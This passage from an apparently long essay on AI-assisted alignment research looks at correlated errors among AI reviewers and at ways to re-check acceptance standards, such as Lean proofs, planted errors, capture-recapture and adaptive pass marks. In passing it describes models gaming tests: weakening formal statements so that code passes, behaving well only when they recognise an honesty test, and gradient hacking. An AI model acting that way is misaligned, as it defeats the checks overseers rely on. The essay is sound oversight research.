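In a chain of AI reviewers, the later reviewer is less likely to notice the problem because it had to pass the flawed standard to become a reviewer and may also have learned from the flawed research. A standard that lapsed at step four and recovered at step seven is counted in the 81 percent as valid at the end, even though the laboratory could have deployed a dangerous system in between. Repairing the standard later is therefore a good solution when a mistaken paper only wastes effort, but not when people use the paper to decide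 whether a system is safe to deploy.

### When two reviewers miss the same errors

A laboratory could make each step safer by using several AI reviewers. How much this helps depends on whether they miss the same errors. If two reviewers each have a miss rate of m, and r is the correlation between their misses, then:

share of errors that both miss = m² + r × m × (1 − m)

Suppose two reviewers each miss 30 percent of errors. If their misses are independent, 9 percent of errors get past both, and the second reviewer catches 70 percent of the errors the first one missed. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, the share that gets past both rises to 19.5 percent, and the second reviewer catches only 35 percent of what the first one missed.

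Kim and colleagues tested whether hundreds of language models made the same errors on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen at random. On another, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did pairs of accurate models from different companies.

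This measure covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it doesn't show how often one model is wrong when the other is.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* measures similarity differently, by subtracting the agreement we would expect from two independent models with the same accuracies. Among 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. Harder questions explained little of the trend.

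In the same paper, all nine AI judges gave higher marks to models similar to themselves, even after the analysis adjusted for those models' accuracy. One judge from the Qwen family rated a small Qwen model 71 percent correct and a more capable Llama model 67 percent. The evidence is correlational, however, and the similarity scores come from multiple-choice tests.

### Whether newer models share more errors

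One possible explanation is that as models improve, they lose their individual errors faster than their shared ones, for instance because they learn from similar data. *Three Ceilings* (2026) builds an economic model on this assumption. If the assumption holds, shared errors will make up a growing proportion of the errors that remain, even though there are fewer errors overall.

A September 2026 test of newer judges fits this pattern. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) asked models which of two chatbot answers was better and compared their choices with trusted labels. Three frontier judges, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were right 91 to 93 percent of the time, compared with 66 percent for five smaller open-weight models. The average correlation between errors was 0.56 among the frontier judges and 0.20 among the smaller models. The paper estimates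 that the three frontier judges together provide about as much information as 1.4 independent judges.

By the formula for two reviewers, two typical frontier judges would both be wrong about 5 percent of the time despite their higher correlation, against about 16 percent for two of the weaker ones. But the second frontier judge would be right on only about 40 percent of the cases that the first got wrong, compared with 53 percent for the weaker pair. A laboratory that assumed its reviewers were independent would therefore overestimate the safety of the frontier pair by a larger factor than that of the weaker pair.

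The results were less clear on a second set of questions, about safety. The three frontier judges again had highly correlated errors, but three of Google's Gemini models shared errors only about as much as the weaker judges did. Training three of the weaker models on preferences didn't reproduce the high correlation, and Hossain and colleagues don't know what causes it.

Wrong labels may be part of the explanation. If the answer key is wrong, every judge that gets the question right will appear to make the same mistake, and these false errors make up a larger share of all apparent errors when judges are good. Hossain and colleagues randomly changed up to 10 percent of the labels for their weaker judges and found little difference, but those judges made so many other errors that we would expect a small effect anyway.

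Other kinds of work also show shared errors:

- In writing code, twelve models often failed on the same inputs. Majority voting between their programs gave less than half the improvement that independence would have given, according to *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026).
- In forecasting, the errors of three AI models had an average correlation of 0.77, while 0.1 to 0.3 is typical for people, according to *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026).
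- In labelling data for social science, generative models had 52 percent of their errors in common on one task, compared with the 13 percent expected by chance, according to *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026).

*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) suggests the opposite. Three frontier models checked whether the work of AI agents met a list of requirements. On average, only 16.1 percent of their errors overlapped on research tasks and 20.6 percent on coding tasks. GPT-5.4, for example, was unusually strict about code and often treated optional conditions as requirements.

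This is closer to research review than a multiple-choice test is, which is some reason for optimism. But a low overlap doesn't necessarily mean a low correlation. If two reviewers were each wrong 28 percent of the time and their errors were independent, both would be wrong in about 16 percent of the cases that at least one got wrong. If each were wrong only 5 percent of the time, the same overlap would mean their errors were moderately correlated.

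### Choosing reviewers that differ

Using reviewers from different companies isn't a reliable way to avoid shared errors. Hossain and colleagues found almost the same correlation between frontier judges from different companies (0.42) as between Gemini models (0.40). *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found that an auditor from a different model family shared no fewer errors with the main judge. Replacing the judge's verdicts gave the largest gain, 10 points, when the new verdicts' errors were least similar to the judge's, and the smallest, 3 points, when they were most similar. This pattern comes from only six set-ups.

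Comparing models' outputs may be a better way to pick a reviewer. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measured how well the raw outputs of 38 models compress together, which roughly indicates whether similar processes produced them. Pairs of models that differed more on this measure failed together less often, even after controlling for capability.

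An older model could also be a useful second reviewer. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, the errors of frontier and open-weight judges had a correlation of only 0.07. But a vote of six frontier and five open-weight judges was right 91.5 percent of the time, compared with 93.3 percent for the three best frontier judges alone. The weaker judges made different mistakes, but too many for their votes to count equally. A laboratory might do better to take another look when one of them objects.

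Adding more reviewers can be useless or even harmful if they make the same mistakes. A third of the wrong mathematics answers that Iyengar examined got past at least six of eight AI judges. Taking the majority of nine verdicts instead of just one raised the miss rate (the share of wrong answers accepted) from 50.7 to 53.4 percent, while the share of correct answers accepted rose only from 93.1 to 95.5 percent. On graduate-level science questions, the same change lowered the miss rate by about a quarter.

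Even a good estimate of the correlation between each pair of reviewers can understate the risk that all of them fail together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models on competition mathematics. All 67 failed on the same 5.2 percent of the problems, more than twice the 2.3 percent predicted from pairwise correlations. No vote among the models could have produced the right answer to any of these problems. There were only 17 of them, so the exact ratio is uncertain.

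### Papers that share an assumption

Several papers can fail for the same reason, just as several reviewers can. In the earlier example from Bowkis and colleagues, ten papers on the safety of Agent N+1 all rely on the same theory.

Suppose each of ten papers has a 20 percent chance of reaching the wrong conclusion. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in 10 million. Now suppose the theory has a 10 percent chance of being false, and that all ten conclusions are wrong if it is. Even if each paper's total chance of being wrong is still 20 percent, the chance that all ten are wrong is now one in ten.

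A reviewer could review each paper correctly and still miss the mistake of treating the ten papers as separate pieces of evidence. The experiments may be sound, and the conclusions may follow from the theory. A laboratory that measures its miss rate one paper at a time would therefore learn nothing about this danger.

Bowkis and colleagues trace such connections to the agents' shared weights and training, to human reviewers with the same biases, and to methods and concepts shared across a field. Some are easy to spot, such as when two papers use the same technique to look inside a model. Others may involve a whole group of papers even though no two of them are correlated.

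The connections can also change suddenly. Several papers might be valid only as long as models can't manipulate their own training (gradient hacking). If Agent N+1 acquires that ability, all of those papers become invalid at once, even if they were correct when Agent N wrote them and reviewers accepted them.

One response is to have an agent select a few key papers so that people have fewer connections to work out, but then the safety assessment depends on the agent's judgement of which papers matter. Another response is to map which conclusions depend on which assumptions, as engineers sometimes do when they argue that a system is safe. That would help with the assumptions people know about. In a chain of reviewers, the hardest assumptions to find would be those that Agent N+1 picked up from Agent N's papers, because the new reviewer would start from the same theory as the work it was supposed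 to question.

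## Checks that outlast a generation, and re-measuring the rest

Reviewers' error rates change with each new AI researcher, but a laboratory can base some verdicts on checks that depend much less on who did the work. These include machine-checked proof, replication on data that nobody optimised against, and predictions recorded before anyone knows the result. Each check still requires some judgement, and people have to keep measuring how accurate that judgement is.

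### Machine-checked proof

In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, an author writes a theorem and its proof in enough detail for a computer to check every step. The checking program applies the same rules to a student's proof and a superhuman AI's. Neither fluent writing nor a thousand attempts will get a wrong proof accepted. Authors can leave a gap by typing the keyword "sorry" or adding an axiom, but a simple search finds both. Lean would have stopped the First Proof solutions that relied on made-up theorems, because it doesn't accept a citation in place of a proof.

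OpenAI's release of AI-written mathematics on 6 October 2026 shows how much such checks can settle when an author is prolific and hard to follow. It contained 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. The manuscripts came from an evaluation in which OpenAI gave an unreleased model roughly 4,000 problems. About 42 percent of the main results had a Lean version, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

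The three manuscripts that OpenAI withdrew a day later all failed because of one sign error. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that it invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. Infobae credits outside experts with finding the error, while Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI credits an internal audit. The checks before the release had missed it, and a complete Lean proof would have exposed it.

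Results without a Lean proof still depend on ordinary review, and there aren't enough reviewers. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, looked at 30 number theory manuscripts, of which only seven seemed relevant to him and only one was verified in Lean. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that a senior mathematician tried to read a paper on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have binned it. When asked for the same article, GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, dismissed at least one of the high-profile results as a hallucination. It may have caught a real error, or it may have been a weaker reviewer judging a stronger author too harshly.

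Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thinks some of the proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve, which would help outsiders estimate how likely a proof is to be flawed before they review it. If the model wrote wrong proofs for 3,000 of its 4,000 problems and OpenAI's screening missed 1 percent of them, the release would contain 30 wrong proofs.

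### Whether the formal statement says what people meant

Lean shows that a formal statement follows from the axioms, but someone still has to check that the statement matches the claim people care about. Buzzard found that the Lean code for about 38 of the 290 theorems in the release doesn't state the paper's main theorem, according to a passage from his blog quoted by the Mastodon user theHigherGeometer (2026). One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary in the paper. Buzzard adds that OpenAI never claimed otherwise. These theorems may all be true, but anyone who accepted every result that came with Lean code would have accepted about 13 percent of them without a formal check of the main theorem.

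Even when the formal statement is right, the written proof may be wrong. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave GPT-6 Astra a false proof of a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof wrongly factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². When they asked for the same argument in Lean, Astra returned a valid proof using the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). The code passed, but that was no evidence that the argument they had supplied was correct.

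Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's best-known result, its September 2026 solution of the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow. In one lemma, the paper bounds a function using four extra derivatives of another function, while the closest Lean result needs five. Elsewhere, the code proves a different bound by a different argument. They don't claim that the written proof is wrong. Hansen thinks the code contains a solution to the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. So readers can rely on the code to establish that the theorem is true, provided the code states it correctly, but researchers who want to build on the paper's lemma can't rely on the code to verify that lemma.

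The formal statement may also be weaker than the question people asked. In October, OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, a framework behind much of particle physics, exists mathematically, and called this part of another famous prize problem. Peter Woit argues in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the Lean code establishes only a weak form of existence, which doesn't count for the official problem unless the solver also proves further properties. His posts are hostile to the project and give one side of the dispute. Running the code again wouldn't settle it, because the dispute is about which statement should be proved.

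Lean therefore reduces the work that needs human judgement, sometimes from a thousand pages of proof to a few pages of definitions. People still miss some errors in what remains, and their miss rate can change with the author. An AI under pressure to produce code that passes could weaken a statement until it can prove the weaker version, and a stronger AI might make the change harder to notice. Bastounis and colleagues also prove that faithful translation from ordinary language is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. That rules out a perfect automatic translator, but a person can still check a particular translation.

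DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, make a broader objection. Almost fifty years ago, they and Alan Perlis argued that people come to believe a theorem by reading, criticising and reusing it, and they see the October release as a flood of unexamined proofs that will exhaust human attention. They also ask who checks the checker. Lean seems much better than human or AI reviewers in this respect, since people can inspect one checking program thoroughly and use it for every later generation. Their point about understanding is harder to answer, because a theorem about a training method may be true but not apply to a real model that breaks one of its assumptions, and someone has to understand the theorem to notice.

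In alignment research, machine-checked proof can cover theorems and some claims about what a program does, but nobody has a formal statement of "this model is honest" that Lean could check.

### Replication on new data

Replication can check many more claims. Suppose a laboratory accepts a training method only if it beats the untrained model by a margin that chance alone would exceed 5 percent of the time. A method with no effect has a 5 percent chance of passing one such test and a 0.25 percent chance of passing two independent ones. These figures hold for any researcher because they depend on how the laboratory drew the test data. They no longer hold once researchers can adjust their methods to the test results, as Anthropic's automated researchers did with their scoring service.

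People still have to judge whether a test measures the property of interest. Chen and colleagues, whose agents trained bad behaviour out of small models, chose that problem partly because benchmarks could show whether a fix worked without relying on a fallible person's verdict. But people had to choose the benchmarks. Some of the benchmarks also use a language model to grade free-form answers, so those results are subject to the model's grading errors. Others use fixed rules, such as matching an answer, and will score the same answer the same way next year.

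Fixed rules can still stop measuring the right thing. If a new model recognises an honesty test and behaves well only during the test, the laboratory can keep replicating its high score. Replication shows that the score is real, but people must still judge what it implies about the model's behaviour outside the test.

The gains also carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large as the ones the agents had trained. This is useful evidence, but the plan to use each generation to help align the next may involve much bigger differences in ability.

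### Predictions recorded in advance

A researcher can fit an explanation to almost any result, but only once the result is known. The frozen method descriptions in Chen and colleagues' study kept agents from inventing a new rationale later, but they didn't test whether the agents could predict the results. A stricter standard would also require a numerical prediction, such as how far deception will fall on a test the agent hasn't seen.

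The odds formula for accepted papers also works for predictions. A correct prediction multiplies the odds that a theory is right by the ratio of the result's probability if the theory is right to its probability if the theory is wrong. If a vague prediction comes true 90 percent of the time under a right theory and 60 percent under a wrong one, success multiplies the odds by 1.5. If a precise prediction also comes true 90 percent of the time under a right theory but only 5 percent under a wrong one, success multiplies them by 18. Reviewers have to judge how precise a prediction is, and they need to see the failed predictions as well as the successful ones.

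This check depends on the researcher's ability. A very capable AI may have seen so many experiments that it can predict the next result well even when its explanation is wrong. If it would succeed 80 percent of the time with a wrong theory, a correct prediction multiplies the odds that the theory is right by only 1.125. The laboratory could test for this by asking another copy of the AI to predict the same result without seeing the theory. If the copy does just as well, the success gives the theory little support.

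Predictions can also help people keep up with the volume of research. Bowkis and colleagues suggest that an agent periodically produce a few new pieces of research that capture the lessons of a large collection of papers. A separate agent then tries to predict the collection's conclusions from those pieces alone, and the pieces are scored on how well it does. People would have far less to check. But a good score shows only that the new pieces preserve the collection's conclusions, including any wrong ones.

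### Planting errors to measure the miss rate again

When the researcher changes, a laboratory needs to measure again how often reviewers miss the errors that these checks leave to them. The most direct method is to plant known errors in papers and count how many reviewers miss. If the true miss rate is m, the chance that reviewers catch all n planted errors is (1 − m)ⁿ. At a miss rate of 5 percent, they would have about a 5 percent chance of catching all 60 errors, so a laboratory that sees no misses among 60 can be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below about 5 percent. With no misses among 300, the upper limit is about 1 percent.

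The upper limit rises quickly if reviewers miss any errors, to about 8 percent for one miss among 60 and about 12 percent for three. The laboratory also needs enough errors of each kind, because testing reviewers on 60 mislabelled columns doesn't measure how often they miss a comparison that rules out the wrong explanation.

Human peer review falls far short of these figures. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?*, sent papers containing nine major and five minor planted errors to 607 reviewers for the BMJ, a medical journal. On the first paper, reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors. Some reviewers then received training, but it had little effect. The averages for the second and third papers were 2.71 and 3.0, so reviewers failed to report about seven in ten major errors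 across the three papers.

That isn't quite a miss rate for papers, because a reviewer who finds two fatal flaws may reject the paper without listing the other seven. But the results suggest that missed errors affected decisions. More than 60 percent of the reviewers who recommended rejection had noticed that the randomisation was biased, compared with fewer than 40 percent of the others.

A standard with a high miss rate can still be useful if people know the rate and allow for it. About 100 planted errors are enough to estimate a rate near 50 percent to within 10 percentage points. To detect a rise from 10 to 20 percent between one generation and the next, a laboratory would need about 200 planted errors for each.

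This method is limited because people can only plant errors they have thought of. The planted errors will resemble the mistakes of earlier AI researchers, which reviewers already know to look for, so the measured miss rate may be too low for a new researcher. A bad result is therefore more informative than a good one. If reviewers miss simple planted errors, we shouldn't expect them to catch subtler ones, but they could catch every planted error and still miss kinds that nobody planted.

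A laboratory can reduce this problem by having the new AI plant the errors. Bowkis and colleagues propose an exercise in which one team prompts an agent to hide errors in a collection of papers, and another team looks for them with the help of agents. The errors would reflect what the new AI can do, and the exercise would show which kinds of error each review procedure misses. But the errors an agent hides on purpose may differ from those it makes by accident.

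Real mistakes are another source. OpenAI keeps earlier versions of its corrected manuscripts public, so experimenters could show reviewers the versions that still contain the errors. These are natural errors by a very capable model, but only ones that somebody found. Reviewers may also have heard about them, and later AI reviewers may have seen the corrections in training.

Reviewers who know they are being tested and expect a planted error in every paper will search harder than usual. The laboratory would get a more realistic figure by mixing a few altered papers into ordinary work, but it would then have to track them and make sure nobody builds on their false results.

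### Estimating the errors nobody found

Capture-recapture is a method for estimating how many errors remain without planting any. Ecologists use it to count animals. They catch and mark some, release them, and see how many marked animals turn up in a second catch.

Suppose one reviewer finds 20 errors in a collection of papers, another finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the first reviewer's errors. If that reviewer also found half of all errors, the 15 must be half of the total:

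estimated total = 20 × 15 ÷ 10 = 30

Together the reviewers found 25 different errors, so about five remain. With so few shared errors, the number remaining could plausibly be anywhere from zero to about 11.

The calculation assumes that the errors the first reviewer catches are no easier for the second reviewer than any others. In practice, some errors are easy for everyone. If there are 120 errors and each reviewer catches half, with a correlation of 0.5 between their catches, then on average both catch 45 of the same errors, and together they catch 75 different ones. The formula then estimates a total of 80 errors, which is two-thirds of the true number, but it implies that only 5 remain uncaught, which is one-ninth of the actual 45.

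This is a serious problem for AI reviewers, whose mistakes often overlap. If neither reviewer can see a certain kind of error, the method can't detect it. In the first example, there could be ten such errors or a thousand, and the two lists would not change.

Other problems push the estimate up. Reviewers who specialise in different things, such as code and statistics, will report few of the same errors even if together they have found nearly all of them. False objections also raise the estimate. If the five errors that only the second reviewer reported are not real, the estimated total falls from 30 to 20. Someone therefore has to confirm each reported error, which is usually easier than finding it but still requires an expert in fuzzy cases.

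Capture-recapture is probably most useful as a warning. If two reviewers who seem equally good report many errors but few of the same ones, many more probably remain. If their lists match almost perfectly, either few errors remain or both reviewers miss the same kinds, and the laboratory needs a different kind of reviewer to find out which.

### Back-testing on finished research

Planted errors are artificial, while errors in new research may take years to find. Back-testing avoids both problems by using research that people have finished but the AI hasn't seen. Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving an agent the records of such a project, including meeting notes, unfinished documents and code, and measuring how well it continues the work compared with people.

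A laboratory could use the same set-up to re-measure an acceptance standard:

1. Choose finished projects whose results appeared after the agent's training data ended, or never left the laboratory.
2. Give the agent the records up to the point before the decisive result, and have it finish the work and state a conclusion.
3. Have reviewers who don't know the outcome accept or reject that conclusion.
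4. Compare their verdicts with what the original project, and any later work, found.

The agent makes its own mistakes here, so they can include kinds that nobody would have thought to plant. First Proof's tests on unpublished problems came close to this setup.

The agent must not be able to look up the answer. Even without internet access, it may guess the outcome just from the project's inclusion, because laboratories tend to write up and preserve their successes. An agent that always concluded "the method worked" would then be right too often. Including abandoned projects would help if someone had established why they failed.

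Bowkis and colleagues also want to test how well agents predict groups of related events. This could show whether an agent can combine evidence that shares a source of error. The test would be much easier in ordinary forecasting, where outcomes arrive on a schedule, than in alignment.

### Moving the pass mark as verdicts arrive

If true verdicts keep coming in, a laboratory can keep adjusting its standard without knowing how the new AI differs from the old one. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) gives a simple rule for doing this. Gibbs and Candès designed it for forecasts that give a range of possible answers and should miss the truth only a set share of the time, but it also works for a pass mark.

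Suppose reviewers score every paper, and the laboratory wants to accept no more than 5 percent of flawed ones. It starts with the score that only 5 percent of flawed papers in its records exceed. Whenever it learns that a paper was flawed, it updates the percentage it uses to set the pass mark:

new setting = old setting + step size × (target − miss)

The miss is 1 if the standard accepted the flawed paper and 0 if it rejected it. With a step size of 0.01, one miss lowers the setting from 5 to 4.05 percent, which raises the pass mark. Each flawed paper that the standard rejects raises the setting by 0.05 percentage points, so 19 rejections cancel out one miss.

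Over time, the average miss rate approaches 5 percent no matter how the papers change. The proof doesn't assume that new errors resemble old ones, so the guarantee is unusually strong for a standard that has to stay valid when the researcher changes.

The guarantee only covers the long run, though. In this example, the average is certain to be within 96 ÷ T of the target after T flawed papers with known verdicts, which is about 10 percentage points after 1,000 papers and 1 point after 10,000. A step size of 0.05 would bring it within 2 points after 1,000 papers, but a single miss would then cut the setting from 5 percent to 0.25 percent, and the standard might suddenly reject most sound work.

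The misses can also cluster, most likely just after a new AI researcher starts work. A laboratory could hit its 5 percent target over the year and still accept a disastrous safety assessment during that period. If reviewers' scores no longer separate good papers from bad, the rule will meet its target by rejecting nearly everything, and the laboratory would at least learn that it needs a better standard.

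The rule also requires verdicts on rejected papers. If people investigate only accepted papers, they will learn which flawed papers the standard missed but not which ones it caught, and the pass mark will keep rising.

### True verdicts that arrive in time

Each of these methods needs something that alignment research may not have:

| Method | What it needs | Where alignment research may fall short |
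|---|---|---|
| Machine-checked proof | A formal statement of the claim | Nobody can yet define honesty or scheming precisely enough |
| Replication | A test that stands for the property of interest | A capable model may behave differently outside the test |
| Advance predictions | Results that a wrong theory would fail to predict | The most important predictions concern models nobody can safely test |
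| Planted errors | Errors like those the new AI makes | The new AI may make unfamiliar ones |
| Capture-recapture | Reviewers who miss different errors | AI reviewers often share blind spots |
| Back-testing | Finished research that the AI hasn't seen | Few questions about very capable models have settled answers |
| Adaptive pass mark | A steady supply of true verdicts | The decisive verdict may come only after deployment |

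The shortage of true verdicts affects nearly all of them. If it takes six months to find out whether a paper was right and a new AI researcher arrives every four, the first verdicts on each researcher's work come two months after its successor has started, so the laboratory is always adjusting its standard to a researcher it no longer uses.

Bowkis and colleagues note that misalignment in current models is often easy to catch, because the models state their intentions in their written reasoning or take obviously deceptive actions. Researchers can therefore often get a true verdict on a claim about a current model. If later models reveal less, researchers will get fewer true verdicts just as the claims become more important.

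Narrower claims are easier to settle. Before training Agent N+1, researchers could predict how often it will cheat on certain coding tasks, whether a monitor will catch it, and how much a given training method will help, then check these predictions in a safe test soon after training. With each generation, they could check dozens of predictions that a weaker model helped make about a stronger one. This still wouldn't show how the model behaves when it has a real opportunity to do harm, but if a research programme kept getting the easier predictions wrong, there would be little reason to trust it on the harder ones.

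### A standard with an expiry condition

Acceptance standards usually remain in use until somebody shows that they have failed, as SWE-bench Verified did. A laboratory could reverse this default by making each standard lapse unless someone measures it again, much as a calibration certificate for a measuring instrument carries a date. An entry might look like this, with invented details:

> This acceptance standard applies to experimental papers by Agent N, working for up to 48 hours with no more than 20 attempts per question. In a March test, reviewers missed 2 of 124 planted statistical errors and 31 of 100 planted errors of interpretation. The standard expires in September, or sooner if the agent's model changes, if its developers train it on these reviewers' verdicts, or if the reviewers change.

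The entry includes the time limit, the number of attempts, the kind of error and any training on reviewers' verdicts, because each can change the miss rate.

A standard's lapse doesn't make its past verdicts wrong. People can still read the new agent's papers and try out its ideas, but they don't count a paper that passed the old review as evidence that the next model is safe until they re-measure the standard. Parts of a paper that rest on a checked proof or a fresh replication keep their value if someone has confirmed that the formal statement or test is the right one.

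The direct cost looks manageable. Suppose a specialist needs four hours to plant an error in a paper, and two reviewers then spend three hours each on it. Sixty papers for each of three kinds of error would take 1,800 hours. At the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers, that would cost $270,000, and 20 specialists could finish in a little over two weeks. An upper limit of 1 percent would need at least 300 papers for each kind of error, or 9,000 hours and $1.35 million. Specialists are more likely to be the scarce resource, since they would have to leave their own research each time a new model arrived.

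A strict test also rejects good standards. If the true miss rate is 1 percent, reviewers will still miss at least one of 60 planted errors 45 percent of the time. A laboratory that allowed no misses on any of three kinds of error would reject such a standard 84 percent of the time. Allowing two misses among 124 errors requires about twice as many papers but gives the same 5 percent upper limit on the miss rate. A standard with a 1 percent miss rate would then pass about 87 percent of the time for each kind of error.

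Delay could be the more serious problem. If laboratories suspend the standard for safety research with every new model while capabilities research continues, safety work will fall further behind, which is Carlsmith's main worry. A laboratory could limit the delay by preparing planted errors and back-tests before the new model is ready, or limit the harm by holding back the model's deployment until the measurements are done. It will be tempted to avoid re-measuring by calling the new model a minor update. A trigger for re-measurement based on ability, such as a set rise on a capability index, would be harder to evade than one based on the model's name, although it would miss a change in training that altered the errors without raising the score.

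The laboratory that wants to deploy the model also has a reason to plant easy errors. An outside body could keep a secret collection of errors and finished projects and run the tests for several laboratories, which would spread the cost and make the results comparable. It would have to replace the material regularly, because reviewers learn from each test what to look for, and the papers could end up in the next AI's training data.
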